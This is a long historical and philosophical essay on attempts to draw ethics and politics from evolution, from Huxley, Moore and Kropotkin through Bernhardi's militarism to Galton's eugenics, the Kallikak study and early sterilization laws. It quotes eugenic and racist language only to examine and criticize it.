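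Huxley gave two main reasons for refusing to take moral guidance from evolution. One was that fitness depends on the environment. If the northern hemisphere cooled, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. The other was that evolution has produced immoral feelings as well as moral ones, so the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist. Knowing how both kinds of feeling arose gives us no new reason to prefer the good ones.

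In an introduction he published the following year, Huxley also doubted that anyone could put selection into practice. He imagined giving the keenest judge of character a hundred children under fourteen and asking which would become useful citizens and which ought to be chloroformed. He thought the judge would have no chance of choosing correctly. This objection is independent of the others, because it would apply even if fitness did measure worth.

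Critics asked how human beings could resist the cosmic process if they were entirely its products. Huxley addressed this in a note to the lecture, comparing morality to the governor of a steam engine, which limits the engine's speed although it is itself part of the engine. The Russian naturalist Peter Kropotkin had already objected that Huxley's 1888 essay ignored how much animals cooperate. His objection corrects Huxley's picture of nature but does not undermine his argument about justification. Wolves hunting deer and gangs of thieves also cooperate, so people would still have to judge whether a particular kind of cooperation was good.

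Huxley did not name Spencer in the lecture but clearly had him in mind. Spencer replied that he had never treated "fittest" and "best" as equivalent. According to Weinstein, Spencer agreed with Huxley that ethics restrains the struggle for existence among human beings, but they disagreed about how far that restraint should go. Spencer wanted to stop people from interfering with one another's freedom, while Huxley thought society also owed its members positive help.

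Ruse connects Huxley's change of mind with his career as an educator and member of royal commissions, and with the agricultural depressions and foreign competition that had made Britain less confident of progress. If Ruse is right, Huxley's politics influenced his view of nature, much as Erasmus Darwin's had. This does not make his argument worse. A more serious weakness is that he said little about how to recognize the "ethically best" and wrote as if decent people already knew.

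### Moore and the naturalistic fallacy

Ten years later, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore (1903) made the objection a logical one in the chapter *Naturalistic Ethics* of *Principia Ethica*. He observed that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of those fittest to survive, whether or not they serve any good purpose. Some of his contemporaries thought that Europeans had shown themselves a higher race by outliving the North American Indians. Moore said this meant that "we can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

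Moore held that "good" names a simple quality that cannot be defined. He called it the naturalistic fallacy to identify that quality with some other property, such as being pleasant or more evolved. He argued that whatever definition is proposed, people can still sensibly ask whether the thing it describes is good. Someone who understands the word "bachelor" has no need to ask whether an unmarried man is one, but someone who understands the word "good" can still ask whether more evolved conduct is good, so "good" cannot simply mean "more evolved." *A Companion to Nineteenth-Century Philosophy* (2019) notes that Moore credited his teacher Henry Sidgwick with exposing the fallacy first.

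PhilPapers' *The naturalistic fallacy* distinguishes three mistakes that philosophers have given this name: defining moral words in non-moral terms, identifying moral properties with non-moral ones, and inferring what ought to be from what is. The open question argument works best against definitions. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O because the two terms differ in meaning, even though water is H2O. Someone could likewise claim that goodness is a natural property, whatever the word means. But chemists had evidence for their identification, and a person who identifies goodness with being more evolved would need a comparable reason, which the fact that evolution has happened does not provide.

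Moore found the fallacy in Spencer because Spencer argued at length that certain conduct is more evolved, then claimed to have shown that it is more ethical, without proving that more evolved conduct is more ethical. Moore also disputed that evolution, in the sense of a rise from lower to higher, is a law of nature. Natural selection is a law, because it states what will happen under given conditions, but the rise of humanity is a single historical episode. Under other conditions, the same law would produce decline or extinction.

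Weinstein argues that Moore misread Spencer, whose standard was happiness, not survival. Good evidence supports this, including the letter to Mill and the reply to Huxley. Spencer's contemporaries often classed him as a utilitarian too. *English Utilitarianism*, a history with a preface dated 1901, has three chapters on him, as many as on Mill. Spencer also gave up his early support for some rights, such as public ownership of land and universal suffrage, when he came to expect bad consequences from them, which is consistent with judging rights by their results.

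Moore's reading was more careful than this defence suggests. He said that Spencer was not the clearest example of the fallacy, and that his main view was probably that pleasure is the sole good and evolution the best guide to getting it. Moore objected that Spencer did not stick to this view, because Spencer thought he could prove more evolved conduct better by showing that it produces more life and that life contains more pleasure than pain. Suppose one society has a million people who each enjoy 10 units of pleasure in a lifetime, and another has five million who each enjoy 1 unit. The larger society has more life, and all of it is worth living, so it meets both of Spencer's conditions. Yet it contains only half as much pleasure, so someone who valued pleasure alone would have to prefer the smaller one.

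Moore also suspected Spencer of assuming that "good" means "productive of pleasure," which would be the same fallacy with a different property. Weinstein's defence clears Spencer of believing that whoever survives deserves to survive, but it does not answer this charge, because showing that Spencer was a utilitarian does not show that he had a sound argument for utilitarianism.

Moore gave evolution a modest role in ethics. Understanding it may help people see which of their aims they can achieve and how. A doctor who understands how bacteria become resistant will use antibiotics more wisely, but cannot learn from evolution that curing patients is good.

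### Julian Huxley, Broad and Ruse

The search for a moral standard in evolution continued despite these criticisms. In 1943 Julian Huxley, T. H. Huxley's grandson, gave a lecture in the same Oxford series as his grandfather and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He wanted a replacement for Christianity, and thought he could identify progress without circular reasoning. He argued that some organisms have gained more control over their surroundings and more independence from them over the history of life, and that this trend continues in human beings as the growth of knowledge, the enjoyment of art and the development of individual personality. He considered an action right if it helped to realize such new possibilities. This standard led him to recommend planning and social reform, whereas Spencer had used evolution to argue against both.

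The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad reviewed the lecture in the journal *Mind* in 1944. He accepted that facts about evolution can help people predict the effects of their actions, and so choose means to good ends. But he argued that such facts cannot show which ends are good in themselves. Evolution contains many trends, including the one that produced *Sacculina*. Huxley could single out the trend towards knowledge and individuality as important only because he already valued them.

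Human values are products of evolution, so a defender of Huxley can say that consulting them does not mean going outside it. But cruelty and tribal hatred also evolved, as his grandfather had pointed out, so having evolved does not make a value good. Huxley's values were mostly humane, and he could have defended them without appealing to evolution.

In a 1985 article, Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson called ethics "an illusion fobbed off on us by our genes" to make people cooperate. On this view, evolution explains why people believe in objective moral duties, but neither evolution nor anything else justifies the belief. Ruse compared the belief to spiritualism after the First World War. Once we understand why grieving parents heard their dead sons at séances, we don't need to suppose that the sons really spoke.

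This position avoids Moore's fallacy, since Ruse does not derive any duty from evolution. It also makes fitness useless as a standard of worth. Ruse thinks people will go on behaving morally because their moral feelings are too strong for philosophy to change, which is roughly what Darwin told Frances Power Cobbe. But Ruse cannot say that a eugenicist is mistaken about an objective moral truth, though he can say that the eugenicist has the facts of heredity wrong or offends sympathies that most people share.

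### Penrose's joke about infertile intellectuals

In 1949 the medical geneticist Lionel Penrose, who held a chair of eugenics in London and disliked its name, read a paper to the Eugenics Society. Its members had worried for decades that poor people had too many children and educated people too few. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) reports that Penrose told them that if fitness is the ability to survive and reproduce, the people eugenicists called the "social problem group" were fitter than their supposed superiors, and "the superiority of the infertile intellectuals is illusory."

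Invented figures illustrate his point. Suppose that 100 professional couples raise 150 children and 100 laboring couples raise 300, and that the children marry within their group and have families the same size as their parents'. In the third generation, the professionals have about 84 descendants and the laborers 675. By the biologist's measure, the laborers are twice as fit in every generation.

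Penrose did not think that this made the laborers better people. His joke exposed a flaw in an argument that had persuaded many eugenicists. They reasoned that the fit are valuable to society and the poor are unfit, so society suffers when the poor have large families. This seems scientific only because the meaning of "fit" changes partway through. If "fit" means leaving many descendants, the poor in this example are not unfit. If it means healthy, clever or law-abiding, the poor may or may not be unfit, but the theory of natural selection no longer supports the claim that the fit are more valuable.

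A eugenicist could reply that modern life had made the wrong people fit, and that society should change this. The geneticist R. A. Fisher, who held the London chair before Penrose, understood the biology. In an early talk quoted in *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, he lamented the low birth rate of the "most valuable classes," but did not call them the fittest. This position is consistent, but it can no longer appeal to evolution for its authority, so Fisher needed some other reason to think those classes the most valuable.

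The confusion between fitness and worth has continued since the Eugenics Society's campaigns ended. Sear and Townsend (2023), in *'Dysgenic fertility' is an ideological, not a scientific, concept*, criticized a study of Norwegian men that tested for "dysgenic" fertility, meaning a tendency for people with undesirable traits to have more children. The study found the reverse, that men with higher cognitive scores had more children, but Sear and Townsend still objected to the concept. They argued that if people with lower scores did leave more descendants, an evolutionary scientist would conclude that those people were better adapted to present conditions, and that calling this a misfortune would require a separate value judgement.

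Valuing a trait can be reasonable, since most people would rather reason well than badly. But it does not follow that people who have the trait matter more. Good eyesight is worth having, and nobody infers that short-sighted people matter less. A eugenicist could accept this and still want future generations to see better or think faster. Even then, the people prevented from having children would count as much as anyone else, and the eugenicist would have to justify what the policy would do to them.

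## Mutual aid, markets, socialism and war: rival political readings of evolution

Spencer and Sumner used evolution to defend free markets, but others used it to argue for socialism, anarchism, peace or war. Darwin had some sympathy with the market. In an 1872 letter quoted in *Evolutionary biology and beliefs*, he complained that trade unions wanted good and bad workmen to work the same hours for the same wages. He feared that cooperative societies would exclude competition too, and called this "a great evil for the future progress of mankind."

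Five years later the German pathologist Rudolf Virchow warned that the theory of descent might encourage socialism. Ernst Haeckel replied that if the theory had any political tendency, it was aristocratic. He argued that in every species a small minority thrives while most individuals die early, so equality is impossible.

### Gautier's answer to Haeckel

Émile Gautier, a young French anarchist, answered Haeckel in *Darwinisme social* (1880), a pamphlet that grew out of his talks to a Paris study circle made up mostly of manual workers. Its title is one of the earliest uses of "social Darwinism" in French. Gautier agreed with Haeckel that human beings are animals and that selection had produced their intelligence by eliminating the weak, but he denied that this had to continue. Sea water freezes at a temperature about two degrees lower than pure water, which breaks no law of nature, because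 salt changes the conditions. Gautier thought human intelligence changes the conditions of selection in the same way. He argued that people had formed societies to protect one another from natural dangers, so a society that lets the weak starve fails at its own purpose. He wanted "aid for existence" to replace the struggle for existence.

He also denied that poverty proves inferiority. He imagined a race in which a few people ride in carriages and the rest go on foot. The first people to use a carriage may well have been cleverer, but their descendants win because they inherited the carriage.

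The carriage race is a good reply to Haeckel, who assumed that the people at the top of society had the best inborn qualities. The comparison with sea water proves less, because it shows that people can relieve the struggle for existence but not that they should. Gautier's reason for relieving it was his view of what society is for, which Haeckel was free to reject.

### Kropotkin in Siberia

In 1883 a French court tried Gautier together with Kropotkin, a prince and geographer turned anarchist who later criticized Huxley's picture of nature. Gautier thought nature was cruel and wanted people to resist it, while Kropotkin thought his contemporaries had exaggerated the cruelty.

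As a young officer in the 1860s, Kropotkin explored eastern Siberia, part of the time with the zoologist Ivan Polyakov. Both had recently read the *Origin* and expected to see animals of the same species competing fiercely. In *Mutual Aid*, Kropotkin (1902) recalled that he looked eagerly for such competition but seldom found it. Instead, he saw the weather kill animals in enormous numbers, with snowstorms in late May, floods in summer and heavy snow again in early October. Most of the country had too few animals rather than too many.

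One autumn, Kropotkin saw thousands of deer fleeing an early snowfall. Scattered groups from a territory almost as big as Great Britain had come together to cross the Amur at its narrowest point. He estimated that the steppes east of Lake Baikal had enough grass for five or ten times as many horses as lived there, but in late winter ice kept them from reaching it. Herds grew if their owners put out even a little hay during the worst frosts. The horses that survived a hard winter were weak and sickly, so he doubted that such ordeals could improve a species.

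He found a theory to fit these observations in a lecture that Karl Kessler, a zoologist at St. Petersburg University, had given at a congress in January 1880. Kessler argued that the need for food sets animals against one another, while the need to reproduce brings them together. He did not deny the struggle for existence, but thought mutual support did more for the progress of species. Another zoologist at the congress pointed out that some falcons were very well equipped for hunting but in decline, while ducks were poorly equipped but sociable, and lived almost everywhere.

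Kropotkin thought Russian zoologists accepted this idea readily because they had worked in huge, thinly populated regions. The historian Daniel Todes later showed, in *Darwin Without Malthus* (1989), that many Russian naturalists accepted evolution but rejected the emphasis on overpopulation that Darwin had taken from Malthus. Darwin and Wallace had done much of their fieldwork in the tropics, where life is more crowded.

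### Two kinds of struggle

Darwin wrote in the *Origin* that he used "struggle for existence" in a large and metaphorical sense, which included two hungry dogs struggling with each other for food and a plant at the edge of a desert struggling against drought. Kropotkin complained that Darwin's followers remembered only the struggle between competitors. Animals that struggle against cold, floods or predators can often do better by helping one another.

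He also attacked the argument from arithmetic, which infers fierce competition from the fact that animals produce more young than can survive. He described villages in southeastern Russia that had plenty of food but no sanitation. For eighty years their birth rate was about 60 per thousand people a year, yet the population had not grown. A third of the babies died within six months, and only about 17 in 100 reached twenty. Those who died were too young to compete for food, so competition for it had not killed them.

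This is a good objection to the idea that animals must constantly fight over food, but natural selection doesn't require fighting. If some babies inherit better resistance to infection, more of them will survive and the resistance will spread. Kropotkin partly recognized this. He described how a change in the forest could gradually produce a new variety of squirrel because more of the better-adapted squirrels survived each year.

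Much of *Mutual Aid* traces human cooperation from tribes and village communities through medieval guilds to trade unions and the London slums, where unpaid members of a workers' club fed 1,800 schoolchildren for two months. Kropotkin argued that governments had crushed the guilds and much of village self-government, but that people kept creating new associations and so could manage without a centralized state. He summed up the lesson he drew from nature as "Don't compete!" and believed that moral progress consists in extending solidarity from the clan to all of humanity.

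Kropotkin admitted that *Mutual Aid* shows animals and people in too favorable a light, and said this was necessary because others had written so much about their violence. But his own evidence creates a difficulty for the last step of his argument, from solidarity within a nest to solidarity with all human beings. His ants share food with every nestmate that asks, and fight terrible wars against other species. He also remarked that success in war depends on how well each side practices mutual aid among its own members. A militarist could agree with all of this, so for that last step Kropotkin had to add the principle that other people's rights are equal to one's own.

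### Kidd and Wallace on equal opportunity

Benjamin Kidd, a British civil servant, titled one chapter of *Social Evolution* (1894) "There is no Rational Sanction for the Conditions of Progress." He believed that progress requires selection and therefore rivalry, but that most people gain nothing from the rivalry and so have no rational motive to endure it. In his view, religion had given them a motive, and it had also softened the ruling classes until they allowed the poor to compete on fairer terms. Kidd welcomed equality of opportunity because it would make the rivalry more intense. According to the English economist J. A. Hobson's 1895 summary of the book, Kidd also saw a danger in such equality, because once the masses had education and power, they might end the struggle and secure a comfortable living for everyone at the expense of future generations. Kidd thought socialism was heading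 toward that outcome.

Alfred Russel Wallace had been attracted to socialism since his teens, when he heard the reformer Robert Owen speak. In his review of Kidd, *The Future of Civilisation* (1894), he was full of praise but reached a more radical conclusion. He argued that equal opportunity requires common ownership of land, an end to inherited wealth, the same education for all children and a sum of money for every young person starting out in life. He expected these measures to make competition fiercer, and communities to form cooperatives to protect themselves from its effects. In a later passage quoted in *Evolutionary biology and beliefs*, he wrote that the state had a duty to organize production, through local authorities, to meet the needs of the producers.

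Wallace also found a biological mistake in the case against socialism. Kidd believed that a population would degenerate without limit if selection stopped. Wallace replied that it would fall only to the average of all the individuals born. Suppose young hares would grow up to run at 60 kilometers an hour on average, but foxes catch the slower ones, so the survivors average 62. Without foxes, the adult average drops to 60 and stays there. Geneticists have since learned that harmful mutations can accumulate when selection relaxes, so a further slow decline is possible, but Kidd did not show that one would occur.

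Wallace also asked Kidd how, if all progress comes from selection, sympathy spread during centuries of violence, when many of the gentlest people entered religious houses and left no children. Wallace supposed that sympathy had evolved earlier and lain dormant. A simpler explanation is that people can learn moral ideas from anyone, including people who have no children.

### Bernhardi and Novicow on war

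The German general Friedrich von Bernhardi called war "a biological necessity of the first importance" in *Germany and the Next War*, which he completed in 1911. He argued that struggle is the basis of healthy development in nature, and that a people that never fought would therefore decay. He did not claim to have learned this from Darwin, and quoted the Greek philosopher Heraclitus to show that the ancients already knew it.

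In a second book, excerpted as *The Inevitability of War* (1912), Bernhardi attributed war's creative power to selection. Without war, he warned, "inferior and degenerate races" might overwhelm healthy ones through their numbers and capital. Penrose's joke applies here too, since a race that grows more numerous in peacetime is the fitter one. Bernhardi had already decided which peoples deserved to win, and he wanted war to stop the others from overtaking them in peacetime.

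The sociologist Jacques Novicow, a Russian subject who wrote in French, had attacked this way of thinking for years, most fully in *La critique du darwinisme social* (1910). He defined social Darwinism as the doctrine that collective killing causes human progress. He argued that a lion kills an antelope for food, which is no evidence that human beings benefit from killing one another. Like Haeckel, he pointed out that armies recruit the healthy, so if war selects at all, it favors the less healthy. Novicow thought that human rivalry was becoming economic and intellectual, and he campaigned for a European federation.

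He underestimated how violent animals can be toward their own species. In the 1970s Jane Goodall's team in Tanzania watched the males of one chimpanzee community kill those of a neighboring one. But his point about recruitment does not depend on how other animals behave.

Each of these writers combined a claim about nature with a claim about what matters:

| Writer | Biological premise | Value premise | Conclusion |
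|---|---|---|---|
| Haeckel | A few individuals thrive and most die early | Society should accept the inequality found in nature | Aristocracy |
| Gautier | Selection is harsh, but human intelligence can change its effects | Society exists to protect the weak | Revolutionary socialism |
| Kropotkin | Mutual aid helps a species more than internal competition does | Other people's rights are equal to one's own | Anarchism |
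| Kidd | Without selection, a population degenerates | Future progress outweighs the comfort of people now alive | Open competition |
| Wallace | Ending individual struggle does not cause unlimited decline | Everyone deserves an equal start | Land reform and cooperatives |
| Bernhardi | War selects the healthiest peoples | Their advancement outweighs the lives lost | War |
| Novicow | War kills the healthiest people | Human welfare matters more than conquest | European federation |

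### Was Kropotkin right about cooperation?

Kropotkin predicted that biologists would one day discover unconscious mutual support even among microorganisms, and they have. Some bacteria release molecules that capture iron, which neighboring bacteria can also use. But a bacterium that makes none of these molecules saves energy and still benefits from its neighbors' molecules. Such cheats can multiply faster than the cooperators around them, even if the whole colony suffers. The benefit of cooperation to the species, which Kropotkin often emphasized, is therefore not enough to explain why cooperation persists.

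In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favors helping a relative. The condition, now called Hamilton's rule, is

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a particular gene through common descent. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own to help a full sibling raise three more. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so *rb* is 1.5. This is more than 1, and a gene that disposes birds to give such help will tend to spread. For a half sibling *r* is 1/4 and *rb* is only 0.75, so selection will work against the gene. Hamilton's rule helps to explain why worker ants, which Kropotkin admired so much, raise their mother's offspring instead of their own.

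Unrelated animals can also benefit from cooperating if the recipient returns the favor, as the American biologist Robert Trivers showed in 1971. If a helper gives up 1 unit and a returned favor is worth 3, the helper gains on average when the chance of a return is above one in three. Animals must also stop helping those that never reciprocate. Vampire bats, for instance, share blood with hungry companions and are more likely to feed those that have fed them. Kropotkin had noticed that social animals deal with cheats, reporting that ants attack a nestmate that refuses to share its food and that sparrows gang up on one that steals straw from another's nest. He saw this as the beginning of a sense of justice. A biologist today would also ask what the attackers gain.

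Later biology therefore supports Kropotkin's claim that cooperation is widespread and often helps animals survive, but not his belief that natural selection tends to avoid competition. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which lets them father their own sooner but does not benefit the species. Some biologists still think that selection between groups has been important, especially in humans. But when Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated such selection in 2007, generosity within groups evolved together with hostility to outsiders, a result that both Kropotkin and Bernhardi could have cited.

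None of these explanations is a recommendation. Someone who sees a half-sister drowning has no reason to calculate *r* before jumping in. Hamilton's rule helps to explain why parents care for their children and why officials give jobs to their nephews, but most people approve only of the parents.

### What chose the values?

If people can combine the same theory with opposed values and reach opposed conclusions without contradicting themselves, their values must have come from something other than the theory. Philosophers say that the theory underdetermines the values.

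The argument works only if the people being compared share a theory. Kropotkin and Bernhardi did not, because they disagreed about nature as well as politics. Gautier and Haeckel are a better test, since Gautier accepted Haeckel's account of selection but rejected his politics. Conversely, Gautier and Kropotkin were both anarchists, although they had very different pictures of nature.

In several cases we can see where the values came from. Wallace heard Owen about twenty years before he thought of natural selection. Gautier's study circle declared in its program that wealth is social in origin and must be social in its uses, a principle that nobody could get from the *Origin*. Kropotkin's case is harder to judge because he went to Siberia before he became an anarchist, and what he saw there may have influenced his politics.

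In *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944), the book that popularized the label, the American historian Richard Hofstadter called Darwinism "a neutral instrument" that could support opposite ideologies. He considered Kropotkin's interpretation as logical as Sumner's, and thought Sumner's had prevailed for a time because American society saw itself in a picture of ruthless competition. He also observed that reformers answered the individualists by stressing group solidarity, and that supporters of imperial expansion then used the same idea to justify conflict between nations.

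Hofstadter was right about values, but he was too generous to some of the biology. Kidd's idea of unlimited degeneration and Kropotkin's claim that competition is always bad for a species were mistakes. Bernhardi's argument that war improves heredity was worse. Wars are decided largely by wealth, alliances, weapons and leadership, and the losing side usually goes on having children, as the French did after Prussia and its German allies defeated them in 1871. An honest reader of Darwin could have rejected that argument without giving up any moral belief, but correcting the biology would not have answered a general who wanted war in order to gain territory.

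## How eugenics turned a theory of heredity into state policy

Francis Galton, an English explorer, statistician and cousin of Darwin, thought a nation could improve its heredity through marriage rather than through war, as Bernhardi proposed. In *Hereditary Talent and Character* (1865), Galton imagined a country that examined its young people every year, matched the ten best men with the ten best women, and gave each couple £5,000 if they agreed to marry. In 1907, Indiana authorized surgeons to sterilize people in its state institutions.

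Eugenicists got from a theory of heredity to state policy through a series of substitutions, not because the policy followed from natural selection. They wanted to measure ability, worth and heredity, but recorded reputation, wages and family gossip because these were easier. Then they, and eventually judges and legislators, came to treat these records as if they measured ability, worth and heredity.

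### Galton's eminent men

Galton wanted to show that talent runs in families. He took a list of 605 notable people who lived between 1453 and 1853 and found 102 family relationships among them, or about one for every six names. Of 39 English lord chancellors, 16 had eminent relatives. He granted that a famous father could help his son's career in politics and the army, so he looked separately at the 330 names from science and literature and found that 51 had distinguished relatives. In those fields, he wrote, there was no favor "beyond the advantage of a good education." But England had no compulsory schooling in 1865, so a good education was itself a very large advantage.

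Galton returned to the problem in *Hereditary Genius* (1869), where he admitted that reputation was the only test of natural ability he could use. He defined natural ability as the qualities that drive and equip a man to do the things that earn a reputation. This definition made famous men able more or less automatically, and it kept a farm laborer's clever daughter out of the data. For comparison, Galton looked at the young relatives whom popes had often adopted and given every social advantage. He thought they achieved less than the sons of eminent fathers. The test was a good idea, but he conceded that he had not studied the Italian families with special care.

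In the 1865 article, Galton had already worked out what selective marriage could do. He divided the young into caste A, chosen for natural gifts, and caste B, which he called "the refuse," and supposed that each married within itself. His figures imply about 2⅔ surviving children per couple in A and 1⅓ in B. In each generation, A grows by a third and B shrinks by a third, so the ratio of A to B doubles. If the castes start out equal in size, the ratio reaches 1,024 to 1 after ten generations.

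Galton expected custom to hasten marriages in caste A and discourage them in caste B. The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the assumptions that someone can sort the children correctly and that each caste's children take after their parents.

### Darwin on aid to the weak

Darwin had believed that people differ mainly in zeal and hard work, but Galton partly converted him to the importance of inherited intellect. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin discussed the worry that civilized societies protect people whom selection would once have eliminated. He gave asylums, poor laws and vaccination as examples, and wrote that nobody who had bred domestic animals could doubt that this must be "highly injurious to the race of man."

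Darwin still believed that people should help the weak. He argued that sympathy for the helpless was a product of the social instincts, and that people could not suppress it without damaging the noblest part of their nature. Deliberately neglecting the weak would be a certain and great evil, done for a benefit that might never come. He concluded that we must "bear without complaining the undoubtedly bad effects of the weak surviving." Diane Paul (2003), in *Darwin, social Darwinism and eugenics*, adds that Darwin thought selection still worked in other ways, since violent men tended to die violently and heavy drinkers to die young. Darwin found every concrete proposal for controlling human breeding either impractical or morally suspect.

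Darwin's biology led him to worry about the weak having children, but his moral beliefs stopped him from acting on that worry. He argued against neglecting the weak, and someone could agree with him and still want to prevent them from having children. Advocates of sterilization later presented the operation as a way to care for people without letting them reproduce.

### Civic worth in pounds and shillings

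Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, from the Greek for "good in stock." In a footnote, which Pearson reprinted in *Life of Francis Galton*, Galton described a science that would give "the more suitable races or strains of blood" a better chance of prevailing over the less suitable, but he did not say what they were to be suitable for.

Galton came closest to an answer in a 1901 lecture, reprinted in *Essays in eugenics* (1909), about what he called civic worth, "however that term may be defined." He assumed that it follows the normal curve, as height does, with most people near the middle and few at either end. He checked this against Charles Booth's survey of London, which sorted the population by earnings, regularity of work and way of life. After rounding Booth's numbers and splitting some of the classes, he found that they fitted the curve fairly well, and concluded that civic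 worth followed it too.

By this measure, a docker hired by the day ranked below a clerk with a steady job, and so did the docker's wife, regardless of what she did for her children or neighbors. Galton called people in the lowest classes "undesirables."

In the same lecture, Galton cited the statistician William Farr, who had calculated the money value of a baby born to the wife of an Essex laborer. Farr estimated what the child would earn in a lifetime, subtracted the cost of keeping him in childhood and old age, and arrived at five pounds. Galton thought a baby destined for one of the highest classes would be worth thousands of pounds. Farr's method gives a negative value to anyone who costs more to keep than he earns, though Galton did not discuss such people.

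In *Eugenics* (1904), a paper he read to the Sociological Society in London, Galton proposed to leave morals out of the discussion as far as possible, because people would never agree about them. He thought eugenics needed only the premise that it is better to be healthy than sick and vigorous than weak, which he believed all creatures accept. Health is worth having, but it doesn't make a person worth more. In the discussion of the paper, the psychiatrist Henry Maudsley pointed out that Shakespeare's parents and brothers were undistinguished. Another doctor, Charles Mercier, asked whether people who honored parents for their children's achievements should also hang them for their children's murders.

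### Pearson and the resemblance of brothers

Karl Pearson, the mathematician who chaired that meeting, gave eugenics better statistics. He developed the modern correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two measurements rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. In a 1903 lecture he reported the results of a seven-year inquiry into family resemblance. For physical traits he had measurements from more than a thousand families. For intelligence and character he relied on the opinions of teachers in 200 schools, according to *Modern Sociology* (1903), a report in the medical weekly The Hospital.

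Pearson found that siblings were about as similar in mind as in body, with correlations of around 0.5 for both, and inferred that heredity was equally strong in both. He later compared this figure with much lower correlations between children's qualities and their home conditions, and concluded that nature mattered far more than nurture.

The measurements of resemblance were real, but siblings share a home as well as ancestors. Brothers from Yorkshire, for example, usually have the same accent, even though accents are not inherited. A few facts about a house cannot capture everything that parents do for their children. A teacher who has already formed an opinion of one brother may also see the next one in the same light.

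Pearson nevertheless drew a political conclusion. "We are ceasing as a nation to breed intelligence," he declared, in a passage that Galton quoted with approval in *The Foundation of Eugenics*. Pearson added that no scheme of education could make up for hereditary weakness, a common opinion among the new experts on heredity, who were giving up Lamarckian inheritance. Aylward and colleagues quote the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett, who wrote that "education is to man what manure is to the pea," meaning that it helps the individual but does not improve what the next generation inherits.

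### Davenport's pedigrees and Goddard's Kallikaks

In the United States, the biologist Charles Davenport wanted to explain human character with Mendel's rules. He founded the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1910, with money from the widow of a railroad magnate. The office trained field workers, most of them young women with college degrees, to visit families and draw up pedigrees. They asked relatives and neighbors about people they could not meet, including the dead, and entered the answers as symbols on a chart. If someone remembered a grandfather as slow, the workers recorded him as a case of hereditary defect. Davenport later suggested that a love of the sea was a Mendelian trait, because it ran in the families of naval officers.

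Henry Goddard, a psychologist at a training school for "feeble-minded" children in Vineland, New Jersey, produced the most famous pedigree. His book *The Kallikak Family* (1912) begins with a girl at the school whom he called Deborah. His field worker, Elizabeth Kite, traced her ancestry to a Revolutionary War soldier, "Martin Kallikak," who had supposedly fathered a son with a feeble-minded girl at a tavern before marrying a respectable Quaker. Goddard made up the surname from the Greek words for "beautiful" and "bad." He counted 480 descendants of the tavern girl and classed 143 as feeble-minded and 46 as normal. The rest were unknown or doubtful. He classed almost all of the 496 descendants of the marriage as normal.

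He took this as a natural experiment, with the same father and two different mothers. He argued that feeble-mindedness was a single recessive Mendelian unit, meaning that it appears only in people who inherit it from both parents. But Kite had judged many of her subjects by reputation or after a short visit, and nobody had tested the tavern girl, whom the book did not name. The two families also differed in money, schooling, food and medical care. Poverty could have produced much of the contrast even if the two mothers had been equally intelligent.

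Genealogists who later identified the family concluded that the founder of the "bad" line was the soldier's second cousin, not his illegitimate son. He was born to married parents and owned land. His descendants included poor farmers, but also a schoolteacher, a bank treasurer and a pilot. Deborah, whose real name was Emma Wolverton, was a skilled woodworker and seamstress and helped look after other inmates. She entered the Vineland school at eight and lived in institutions until she died in 1978, at 89.

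Goddard's way of classifying people was no sounder. He used the Binet test, which compares a person's performance with that of typical children of various ages, and classified adults with a mental age of eight to twelve as "morons," a word he invented. When the US Army tested its recruits during the First World War, nearly half the white draftees fell into this range. It was implausible that so many were feeble-minded, which suggested that the test did not measure what Goddard thought. In 1928 he conceded that feeble-mindedness was not incurable and that most such people did not need to live in institutions.

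### Heron's criticism

Much of this was open to criticism from the start. In 1913 David Heron, who worked under Pearson at the Galton Laboratory in London, published *Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*, a 62-page attack on the American data. According to the Legacies of Eugenics project's page on the work, Heron found that field workers were told to "make a special search" for the relatives the theory required. The tables also contradicted one another, so that people who had "died early" in one place had married and raised twelve children in another. Davenport counted alcoholism as normal, as a latent defect or as an open one, depending on which made a pedigree fit the theory.

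Heron's strongest point used Mendel's logic. If a defect is recessive, two parents who both have it can pass on nothing else, so all their children must have it too. Even one normal child therefore counts against the theory. Heron counted 10 exceptions out of 112 in one set of the Americans' cases and 15 out of 22 in another. Davenport had explanations for these exceptions, but no independent evidence that the explanations were true.

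Pearson and Gustav Jaederholm followed in 1914 with tests of 300 children classed as mentally defective and 250 normal children in the schools of Stockholm. The scores of the two groups formed a continuous range, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single hereditary unit separates them.

Hamish Spencer and Diane Paul (1998) point out in *The failure of a scientific critique* that Heron and Pearson identified most of the errors for which these American eugenicists are now notorious, but that their criticism had little effect. One likely reason is that the critics were eugenicists too. Heron objected to Davenport's advice that "weakness should marry strength" because following it would hide defects in normal-looking children for generations, and Pearson also wanted to segregate people.

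The editor of the Journal of Heredity relied on this agreement in *Feeble-mindedness* (1915), a review of a later study by Goddard. He accepted that mental ability has no sharp dividing line and suggested that many hereditary units were involved. But he called the manner of inheritance a "purely technical" question and thought the fact of inheritance was enough to justify a eugenic campaign. This was a mistake, because how a trait is inherited largely determines whether segregation or sterilization can make it less common, as geneticists soon began to calculate.

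### Segregation and sterilization

The political climate had changed since Darwin wrote. Paul argues that Darwin and Galton distrusted government too much to propose that it restrict breeding, but that the idea seemed sensible to people who had come to believe in experts and state planning. British officials had rejected large numbers of recruits for the Boer War as unfit, which many people took as proof that the nation was deteriorating. Conservatives, liberals and socialists all worried about the birth rate of the poor.

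Indiana legalized the sterilization of inmates in 1907, before Davenport's pedigrees and five years before Goddard's book on the Kallikaks. Harry Sharp, a doctor at one of the state's reformatories, had been performing vasectomies on prisoners since 1899, before any law allowed it. The 1907 act stated that heredity plays a most important part in transmitting crime, idiocy and imbecility. It let a committee of experts and an institution's board approve sterilization if they judged that an inmate should not have children and was unlikely to improve. Goddard's book later gave legislators elsewhere a better argument for the policy.

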